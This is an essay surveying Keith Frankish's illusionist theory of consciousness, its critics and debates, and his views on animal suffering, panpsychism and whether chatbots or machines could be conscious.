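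This makes the argument look a little slippery, because any definition that says very little is compatible with zero qualia, while any that says more starts to sound like a definition of classic qualia. A physicalist could reasonably answer that she never wanted more than Schwitzgebel's obvious feature. Her remaining disagreement with Frankish would then be largely about whether to call that feature "phenomenal".

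### The case for illusionism

*Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) developed these doubts into a programme. Frankish acknowledged that the view was not new, listing Dennett, Humphrey, Georges Rey and Derk Pereboom among its defenders and noting that the physicalist U. T. Place had called phenomenal properties "mythological" in 1956. He gave the view its name and set out the alternatives. He had presented earlier versions of the paper in several places, including a "consciousness cruise" in June 2014, and Chalmers had commented on the drafts in detail.

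Frankish compares three positions on phenomenal consciousness to three responses to apparent psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought alone. Suppose a man appears to bend a spoon without touching it. One witness might decide that psychic forces exist and that physics needs major revision. Radical realists, such as dualists, take this attitude to phenomenal consciousness. Another witness might accept that the man's mind bent the spoon but attribute this to electromagnetism or some other known force. Conservative realists, who include most physicalists, similarly hope to explain phenomenal consciousness with existing science. An illusionist is like a witness who suspects a trick and wants to know how the man did it.

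Frankish's main objection to radical realism is that it gives qualia no causal role. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, then the non-physical hurtfulness of a burn can't make anyone pull her hand away. Conservative realism avoids this problem by making qualia physical, but he thinks it keeps collapsing into illusionism, for the reasons he gave in 2012. He uses the term "weak illusionism" for the view that there really are feels and that introspection is wrong only in presenting them as private and ineffable. He says this view could equally be called "weak realism", and gives Carruthers, his old supervisor, as an example. Weak illusionism is also close to the neutral position he had relied on against zombies.

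Frankish also has a positive argument, which he takes from Chalmers, who states it without accepting it. If we can fully explain why people believe in something without mentioning the thing itself, as we perhaps can with UFOs, we have a reason to stop believing in it. Many anti-physicalists agree that physical causes can explain everything people say about their qualia. A zombie would insist that it had qualia with as much conviction as we do, so our own insistence is poor evidence that we have them.

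Frankish also argues that when something resists physical explanation and shows up only from one point of view, the simplest explanation is usually that it isn't there. He quotes the magician James Randi, who said that if Uri Geller was using divine powers to bend spoons, he was "doing it the hard way".

Illusionism holds that nobody has phenomenal consciousness. If that is all zombies lack, then we are all zombies. Frankish accepts this in a technical sense but denies that we have no inner life, since he thinks an inner life consists of introspective awareness that zombies would share.

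In *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness*, he discusses an experiment by Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma, who found that people were more likely to call such beings conceivable when they were described as "zombies" than as "duplicates". Although the result suits him, he points out that "duplicate" may bias people the other way, because they may imagine a copy that comes with whatever normally accompanies a brain, when the argument requires a copy of the physical properties only. In any case, he thinks we can learn from the answers how people conceive of consciousness, but very little about what it is.

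### Seeming without an inner picture

In an interview with Katarína Sklutová for *Illusionism and Its Place in Contemporary Philosophy of Mind* (2022), Frankish defined being under the illusion of perceiving something as undergoing all the psychological effects that perceiving it would cause, including the beliefs, emotions, memories and associations. Someone under the illusion of having qualia therefore believes, feels and reacts just as they would if they were aware of qualia. This definition doesn't require a picture in the mind. If the illusion of blueness were a blue picture, illusionism would be circular, because the picture would need a blueness of its own. The word "illusion" also suggests an inner viewer, but the definition doesn't require one, because the whole person is under the illusion.

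Learning that qualia are illusory doesn't make the illusion go away, any more than measuring the lines in an optical illusion makes them look equal. Talk of qualia doesn't become pointless either. In an example from the 2016 article, Lucy comes out of *King Lear* saying that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. She is talking about the fictional anguish, which really moved her, and not the actor's gestures, which weren't heart-breaking in themselves. Frankish suggests treating everyday talk about the feel of experiences in the same way.

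Frankish replaces Chalmers's hard problem with what he calls the illusion problem, which is to explain why we seem to have qualia if we have none. He offers no detailed solution in the 2016 article, but he sketched one for Sklutová.

Suppose a wasp stings a woman on the hand. Her nerves send signals to her brain, which works out what has happened and makes the result available to the systems that control memory, emotion, planning and speech. As these systems react, she snatches her hand away, feels alarmed, remembers an earlier sting and expects the pain to get worse. On Frankish's account, nothing so far involves an illusion.

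But humans also evolved an ability to monitor their own reactions, which helps them tell other people how something affected them and plan to avoid it next time. Tracking every detail of the reactions wouldn't help with this, so the brain uses a simplified model of the overall pattern. The model lets the woman recognise the sting, compare it with a burn and say that it was nasty. It doesn't reveal that she is recognising a huge set of reactions. She finds something distinctive that she can't break down or describe, and takes it for a simple quality of her experience. The model also blends with her perception of the world, so the quality seems to be in her hand as well as in her mind.

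This explains rather well why people find qualia so hard to describe, but less well why a particular shade of red seems the way it does. Frankish concedes that the apparent richness of experience is hard to account for, and Rey, who is on his side, thinks colour may be especially hard to explain.

### The special issue

The article opened a double issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and seventeen commentaries and Frankish's reply, *Not Disillusioned* (2016), followed it. Imprint Academic reprinted the collection as a book in 2017, under the article's title. In his reply, Frankish sorts the commentators into advocates, explorers, sceptics and opponents.

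Humphrey, whose theory Frankish had used as a model, rejected the label and said that calling consciousness an illusion was "bad politics". Blackmore (2016), in *Delusions of consciousness*, thinks that people have many false beliefs about consciousness, such as that it flows in a continuous stream, but she does not deny that it exists. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who thinks the brain keeps a rough model of its own attention, preferred to call consciousness a "caricature" of something real. Frankish adopted the word, and now says that introspection gives us a caricature that is useful and not a defect. He thinks the illusion is the theory of private qualities we build on it.

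Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, doubts that there is any illusion to explain, because few people outside philosophy departments find their own experiences mysterious. He recommends that philosophers stop talking about qualia. Frankish compares this advice to a comedy sketch in which Bob Newhart plays a psychiatrist who only tells his patient to "Stop it!" Frankish agrees that people need some introduction to the idea of qualia before it can mislead them. But he replies that people also need some grasp of probability before a probability puzzle can mislead them, and their mistake is still systematic.

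In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, the philosopher James Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that if physicalism is true, consciousness must be an illusion, and argues that there is no stable position in between. But he thinks physicalism is false. He argues that people worked out their physical picture of the world from conscious experience, so if experience is an illusion, they are like Egyptologists who discover that the book their subject has relied on for a thousand years is completely unreliable. Tartaglia concludes that there must be a reality behind experience that lies outside objective space and time, much as a sleeper's bedroom lies outside the dream. He says we can know nothing substantive about it.

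Frankish answers that the illusion is much smaller than Tartaglia supposes. A man who sees a red postbox is right that there's a postbox and, if redness is a way of reflecting light, that it is red. He is wrong only about the reddish feel inside him. This seems a good reply, since people can read a thermometer correctly while being quite mistaken about how it works. Also, a reality that nobody can say anything about doesn't explain much.

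### Objections and replies

The quickest objection is that illusionism contradicts itself. The American philosopher John Searle held that with consciousness the appearance is the reality, so if it seems to me that I'm in pain, I am. Biplab Karak (2024) makes a similar complaint, that the illusions themselves seem some way to us and so bring back what illusionism was meant to remove. Frankish replies that this depends on what "seems" means. If seeming to be in pain means having an experience with a painful feel, the objection is trivially correct. But illusionists mean that a person's brain represents her as having such an experience, and a representation can be false.

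Kammerer suggested an explanation for why this reply is so hard to accept. He thinks that humans have an innate theory of what it is to be fooled by an experience, on which a man who hallucinates a dog is in the same mental state as someone who really sees one. By that theory, a man who is fooled into thinking he is in pain must be in the same state as someone in pain, so he is in pain. On this account, illusionism sounds absurd because people can't express it using their everyday concept of illusion. Frankish finds the idea promising, but admits that it wouldn't show that illusionism is true.

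Other critics say that qualia are facts any theory has to respect, and that even a complete explanation of what we say and believe about them would leave them out. Frankish answers that everyone accepts that we are inclined to report qualia, but reports can be mistaken. To rule out a mistake, Chalmers and Martine Nida-Rümelin appeal to acquaintance, a direct awareness of one's own experience that doesn't depend on any representation and so cannot be wrong. Frankish objects that such awareness could never affect what anyone thinks or says, because thinking and speaking depend on representations. He doesn't expect to convince Nida-Rümelin, who is not a physicalist, and he thinks their disagreement is "close to bedrock."

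Jesse Prinz, a physicalist and a realist, argues that illusionism leads back to realism. He says people learn the word "pain" from examples, so if those examples are brain states, then "pain" refers to brain states and pains are real. Frankish replies that a word people learn from examples can also carry a description, which may be badly wrong. For example, villagers could point to real women they called witches, but none of those women were witches.

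Prinz also suspects that the illusion problem is as hard as the problem it replaces. If the seeming is itself a conscious feel, illusionists have explained nothing. If it is only a belief, it is too coarse, because people can see far more shades of colour than they have beliefs about. Frankish suggests that the brain could represent fine differences without any feel. He adds that the more magical a feat appears, the easier it usually is to fake than to perform. That is true of stage tricks such as sawing a woman in half, but a magician's audience already has experiences to manipulate. Prinz asks whether a trick can produce the appearance of experience itself.

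In *Illusionism's discontent*, Katalin Balog says Frankish presents illusionism as "the least unpalatable of three rather defective positions". She asks how we could have acquired concepts of qualia if nobody has ever had qualia. A person can invent the idea of a unicorn by combining the ideas of a horse and a horn, but the idea of how pain feels doesn't seem to have parts. Frankish suspects that it does, and offers people with pain asymbolia as evidence. They recognise their pains but don't mind them, so the ordinary concept of pain may include an emotional component that theirs lacks.

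Balog's question is probably the best one for opponents to pursue, because illusionists can't dismiss it by saying it assumes that qualia are real. They need a theory to answer it, and they don't yet have one. Frankish calls it "a major challenge". He accepts Balog's description of his suggestions as hand-waving, but says it is "hand-waving in the direction of a coherent research programme".

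## How illusionism became his best-known position

When Frankish's article on illusionism came out in 2016, Dennett had been defending much the same view for a quarter of a century. Frankish acknowledged this when he told Maden (2021), in *Mind Chat’s Philip Goff and Keith Frankish On Why We Are Conscious*, that Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* was "the first thorough presentation of an illusionist view". Yet the view is now often named after Frankish. Closer To Truth's reference entry, which he checked in September 2025, credits him with the term and acknowledges Dennett's earlier work, but is titled *Frankish’s Illusionism*.

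The label and the article probably explain much of illusionism's prominence among Frankish's views. Dennett had made his case across several books, mixed in with his views on much else. Frankish put the position into one paper, compared it with its rivals, and published it alongside a whole journal issue of replies. This gave both supporters and critics an obvious source to cite. Chalmers, an opponent of illusionism, also helped to publicize it. The host of The Consciousness Podcast's *Illusionism* (2018) first heard of Frankish's theory in a keynote speech by Chalmers.

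Illusionism remained unpopular even after it became well known. Maxim Gorbachev, who reviewed the 2017 book version of the special issue and later wrote a paper on illusionism with Frankish, reported that most philosophers still thought it "a marginal position". Even physicalists usually preferred some kind of realism.

### A week at sea

Illusionists are usually a minority, but they were the majority at a conference on consciousness and free will held from 12 to 19 June 2014. A Moscow research group organised it aboard the schooner *Rembrandt van Rijn*, off the west coast of Greenland. According to the organisers' account in the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies' *Conferences and the round table discussions* (2018), speakers presented a colleague's views instead of their own, along with the main criticisms, and the colleague then replied. Chalmers presented the philosopher Andy Clark's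 views, for example, and Clark presented Humphrey's.

Philip Goff, a British philosopher who was also on board, wrote about the trip that month in *Could Consciousness be an Illusion?* (2014), a post on his blog, Conscience and Consciousness. He described illusionism as the consensus view, with himself, Chalmers and Nida-Rümelin as the official opposition. This overstated the support for illusionism. Two years later Prinz, another passenger, argued against it in print, and Humphrey rejected the label.

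Frankish presented an early version of his article on the cruise. Dennett, Humphrey, Pereboom, Prinz, Nida-Rümelin and Goff spent a week there arguing about these ideas with him before they wrote commentaries for the 2016 issue.

Goff agreed with Frankish on more than he had expected. Both think that no ordinary neuroscientific theory will explain why the brain has the kind of inner life realists believe in. Goff concludes that the theory of matter has to change, while Frankish concludes that there is no such inner life. Goff wrote that he was more certain of the throbbing pain he had in his left knee than of the external world.

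Goff also had a more careful argument, based on his view that beliefs are themselves a kind of conscious experience. If so, anyone who believes she is conscious is right, because having the belief makes her conscious. The argument is valid, but Goff admits that its premise is highly contentious. In Frankish and Sklutová, Frankish points out that physicalists have many other accounts of what makes a thought be about something.

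### Choosing the word

In the 2016 article, Frankish considered calling his view "eliminativism" but decided against it, partly because the term suggests a wider rejection of folk psychology, including beliefs and desires. He had spent years defending the existence of beliefs, so he had good reason to avoid that impression.

Frankish discussed alternative names for the position in *Keith Frankish on Illusionism about Consciousness*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. He thought "irrealism" sounded dismissive. "Fictionalism" was his second choice, but people usually make up fictions on purpose, and he didn't want to seem to be calling anyone a liar. He wanted a provocative word, and he liked "illusion" partly because of stage magic, in which the method is always disappointing compared with the effect, just as neurons can seem an inadequate explanation of the taste of coffee.

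The word "illusion" has both provoked and misled people, since many still picture an illusion as a show in the mind. Frankish conceded on the podcast Hear This Idea that having to redefine the word was "a little bit of a defect in the name", though he hoped it gave him a chance to explain the point better. He asks people who complain about the name to suggest a better one.

### Strawson and the "consciousness deniers"

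In March 2018 the philosopher Galen Strawson published the essay "The Consciousness Deniers" in the *New York Review of Books*. He called the denial of consciousness the silliest claim ever made. In a later article he argued that if the deniers are right, "there is no suffering", and nobody has ever caused anyone pain, even by torture or genocide.

Dennett answered this sort of charge by saying that "of course, consciousness exists; it just isn't what most people think it is". Strawson replied that Dennett was using the word "consciousness" in a sense that excludes what it actually means.

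In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) compares the dispute over pain to one from the history of medicine. The ancient Greeks called epilepsy the sacred disease and thought that gods sent it. When Hippocrates said that it had a natural cause, he was not denying that people had seizures. He and his opponents could point to the same patients and disagree about what was wrong with them. Similarly, Frankish says, if somebody punches him on the nose, he enters a state that he strongly dislikes and has learned to call "pain". Illusionists and realists can both point to that state and disagree about whether it has a private quality.

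This answers the charge that illusionists think nobody suffers, but it fits awkwardly with Frankish's earlier reply to Prinz about witches, in which pointing to examples was not enough. Frankish needs "pain" to work like "epilepsy" and "qualia" to work like "witch". That position is consistent, but Strawson thinks "pain" means the private quality, and the example of Hippocrates can't show that Strawson is wrong.

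### The meta-problem

Chalmers doesn't accept illusionism, but he found a question that illusionists and their opponents could both work on. In "The Meta-Problem of Consciousness" (2018), he asked why people think there is a hard problem. Philosophers write books and give lectures about the hard problem, and something in their brains must cause them to do so. Cognitive scientists can look for those causes without first deciding whether qualia exist.

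Chalmers's "meta-problem" is close to what Frankish had called the "illusion problem", a name Chalmers had suggested to him. Frankish dislikes "meta-problem" because it implies that there is a real hard problem, though he admits that "illusion problem" is biased the other way. He stated his position in the title of his 2019 response, "The Meta-Problem is the Problem of Consciousness". In his view, scientists who had fully explained how people sense and react to the world, and why they believe in qualia, would have nothing left to explain about consciousness.

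In Frankish and Sklutová he describes three ways the research could turn out:

- Scientists might find a reaction that they can't explain unless qualia are real. This would count decisively against illusionism.
- They might explain every reaction, but people might remain convinced that something was missing. That would be some reason to keep thinking about the hard problem.
- They might explain every reaction, and people might lose that conviction or stop trusting it. Frankish expects this.

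Only the first result would settle much. The other two depend on how people feel after hearing the explanation, and people can lose interest even in a good question. But Frankish is right that the research is worth doing whichever side wins.

Frankish told Hear This Idea that he wanted to see a large, funded project involving several disciplines. He was puzzled that scientists had never really taken up such a programme, which Dennett had outlined thirty years earlier. Many have looked instead for the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that goes with being conscious. Frankish thinks this search rests on a mistake. Drawing on work by Elizabeth Irvine, he notes that spoken reports, eye movements and button presses often give conflicting evidence about whether someone was conscious of a stimulus. He thinks these measures pick up different reactions, whereas if consciousness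 were like a light that is either on or off, scientists would have to work out which measure to trust.

### Mind Chat and panpsychism

Since 2016, Frankish has put much of his effort into reaching people outside philosophy departments. The online magazine *Aeon* published his essay "What if your consciousness is an illusion created by your brain?" in 2019. In 2020 he gave six lectures at Moscow State University, which the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies released online as *The Illusionist view of consciousness* (2022). In one of his many interviews, he told Hear This Idea that he is asking people to see their own minds differently, and that if they don't see it, "this is my problem, not their problem". He also said that he finds it hard to keep the new picture in view himself.

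In 2021 he and Goff started Mind Chat, a YouTube show and podcast on which they interview scientists and philosophers about consciousness. Goff defends panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a fundamental feature of all physical matter. Panpsychists think that the smallest particles have extremely simple experiences, which combine into richer ones in brains. As Maden observed, Goff thinks that consciousness is everywhere, while Frankish denies that the kind Goff means exists at all.

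In *Galileo's Error* (2019), Goff argues that physics has succeeded since Galileo by describing only what matter does. Physicists describe an electron's mass and charge, which are ways of affecting and responding to other things, but they don't say what the electron is apart from that. Goff thinks each of us knows what one piece of matter is like from the inside, because our experience is part of the nature of our own brain. The simplest guess, in his view, is that the rest of matter is like that too.

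Frankish wrote a paper called "Galileo's real error", and an account he gave on Hear This Idea suggests what he thinks the error was. In that account, people naturally take colours and tastes to be out in the world. Early modern scientists found no place for such qualities in a world of measurable matter, so philosophers moved them into the soul. Later scientists rejected the soul, which left the brain as the only place to put the qualities, and they fit no better there.

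Frankish's main reply to panpsychism is his 2021 paper "Panpsychism and the depsychologization of consciousness". He accepts much of Goff's reasoning. If qualia are real and distinct from anything physical in the brain, it would be strange if only brains had them, since other fundamental properties aren't confined to such complicated objects. It would be neater if all matter had them. But he takes this conclusion as a reason to reject the assumption that qualia are real.

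The paper's title names what he thinks has gone wrong. According to Closer To Truth, Frankish holds that realists identify consciousness with qualities that have no essential connection with anything a mind does, so an inert object could in principle have them. If the essence of pain were a quality separate from wanting the pain to stop, for example, a stone could have that quality, even though it wants, notices and remembers nothing. Frankish thinks a theory that allows this is no longer about the mind.

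Goff can accept nearly all of this and keep his view. He told Maden that the reality of his own pain is "totally undeniable", so he won't give up the assumption about qualia. He and Frankish agree that belief in qualia leads naturally to panpsychism, but Goff welcomes that result, while Frankish takes it as a warning against the belief. A physicalist who thinks that qualia are brain states can reject the first step and has no reason to follow either of them.

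### Why pain is bad

Kammerer, himself an illusionist, offers a subtler version of Strawson's moral complaint. He imagines a man, Piotr, who wakes every night and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. In the morning he remembers nothing, and the pain has left no trace. The hour still seems terrible because of how it feels. Kammerer then imagines Piotr's zombie twin, who undergoes the same physical processes but feels nothing. The twin's hour doesn't seem quite as bad. But if illusionism is true, all suffering is like the twin's, so perhaps illusionists should think that suffering matters a little less than they had supposed.

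Frankish replies that we imagine the two men in different ways. To imagine Piotr, Frankish remembers his own worst pain and tells himself that it had a special private quality. To imagine the twin, he thinks of a rough list of brain functions, which seems milder. If illusionism is true, the pain he remembered was made up of such functions, and anyone who fully imagined the twin's state would be imagining exactly what Piotr goes through.

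He then reverses the example by removing every reaction from Piotr's pain and leaving only its pure quality. Piotr isn't tense, his heart isn't racing, he can think calmly about pleasant things, he doesn't want relief, and he doesn't even believe that he is in pain. Frankish can't imagine such a state, and he certainly doesn't think it would be worse than having all the reactions without the quality. This argument is more persuasive than his first reply because a reader can try the thought experiment without already accepting illusionism.

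So Frankish thinks pain is bad because it seizes the sufferer's attention, disrupts what they are doing and makes them strongly want it to stop. The illusion of a private quality comes later, when introspection simplifies these reactions, and it isn't what makes them bad. Similarly, Frankish and Sklutová say that being aware of a wound isn't what makes the wound bad. On his view, pain is bad even for an animal that can't introspect and so has no illusion about it.

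Frankish also disagrees with the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1974 that humans could never know what it is like to be a bat. Frankish thinks we can, if we study carefully enough what bats can tell apart by echolocation, what attracts or frightens them, and what they remember. He wants scientists to build profiles of this kind and place each species in a "consciousness space" with many dimensions. They could then ask in what ways a lobster is conscious instead of whether it is.

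When Frankish argued on Hear This Idea that realists know little about consciousness in animals, one of his interviewers, Rob Long, objected. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has suggested that consciousness seems to help humans with certain tasks, such as some kinds of learning, so realists can look for the same abilities in animals. Frankish replied that if qualia are non-physical, they can't have such effects without interfering in the chain of physical causes, and that if they are physical, nobody can understand how. This reply is too strong, because Birch doesn't have to solve the hard problem to run an experiment, just as doctors didn't have to understand aspirin to see that it worked. In practice, Birch and Frankish would want many of the same experiments. They differ over whether the results would describe an animal's experience or only provide evidence of it.

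Frankish admits that such research wouldn't show how much weight to give an animal's interests. On Sentientism, he said that human self-reflection marks a sort of bright line, but that no such line separates mammals from simpler organisms. He said that even a microorganism withdrawing from salt has interests of a sort. He called factory farming "awful for the creatures" and said that he eats some meat and doesn't particularly like himself for it.

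### Machines

Frankish was thinking about conscious machines well before chatbots became common. In his 2016 reply to commentators, he predicted that humanoid robots would give people conflicting intuitions. People talking to a robot would find it hard not to think of it as conscious, but they would feel sure it wasn't when they considered how engineers had built it. He hoped this conflict would make people examine their concept of consciousness. In 2018 he wrote an article for *Philosophy Now* called "What Is It Like To Be A Bot?"

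Frankish made his fullest recent remarks in a 2025 podcast interview with the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines (PRISM), which published a written summary titled *Keith Frankish*. He compared consciousness with life. Biologists once thought that living things needed a vital force, because no arrangement of dead matter seemed enough. They gave up the idea as they learned about genetics, development and evolution, and nobody concluded that life was unreal. Frankish expects people to give up the idea of qualia in the same way.

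Realists have a standard answer to the comparison between qualia and the vital force. Biologists introduced the vital force to explain things that living bodies do, such as growing and healing, and could drop it once they had explained those things in other ways. Realists believe in qualia because they think they are directly aware of them, not because they need qualia to explain behaviour. Frankish therefore needs a separate argument to show that they are mistaken about this awareness.

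Frankish doesn't think "building machine consciousness" is a clear aim. He thinks engineers should decide which parts of an experiencing creature's life they want to reproduce, and how fully. They might give a machine several senses, a model of its surroundings, control over its own actions, attention, something like emotion, and lasting memory. Whether to call it conscious would then be a question of where to draw the line. "Focus on the functions and let consciousness look after itself," he advised. He suggested starting with very simple agents that have to survive in a changing environment.

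Frankish told PRISM that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, don't meet these conditions. He called their interactions with the world "impoverished" and thinks the models distract from the real questions about consciousness. He also thinks people are too easily impressed by fluent language. A chatbot that talked about its rich inner world would not persuade him that it was conscious, but he thinks many animals that can't speak probably are.

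Frankish finds it harder to say what chatbots are doing when they talk. In *What are large language models doing?* (2024), he asks whether they converse with us or produce text mechanically, like a parrot or a printer. According to the chapter's abstract, we can predict a chatbot's replies very well by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and for a follower of Dennett that is a strong reason to say it has them, but it is hard to believe that a chatbot wants to tell anyone anything.

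Frankish treats moral concern as a separate matter. A machine would deserve it if things could go well or badly for it, and to build one, engineers would have to "create creatures that matter to themselves". Such a machine would keep itself going, have goals that protect it, and react strongly to harm in ways that shaped what it learned and did next. He thinks it would look more like artificial life than like a language model. This follows from his view, given on Sentientism, that nothing mattered to anything until there were organisms that worked to hold themselves together.

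But this seems to require more than his account of pain does. If pain is bad because of the distress and the desire for it to stop, then a machine with those reactions would be badly off even if it had no interest in its own survival. Frankish could reply that nothing would have such reactions without first having something to protect. That may be true of animals, which evolved, but engineers might build a machine that has the reactions and nothing to protect.

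His more immediate worry is that AI is getting in the way of people learning about the world. He told Sentientism that it distances them from reality, much as factory farming distances them from the animals they eat.

### Books still to come

Frankish's own account of how the illusion arises is still a sketch, which he presented as the "reactivity schema theory" at a conference in Siena in June 2024. Some online lists date his introduction for Routledge, *Consciousness: The Basics*, to 2021, but it had not appeared in 2026, and booksellers give various dates in 2027. The University of Sheffield also mentions a planned monograph on illusionism. The 2017 volume consists mostly of other people's responses to him, so he has yet to publish a full-length book of his own on the view he is best known for.
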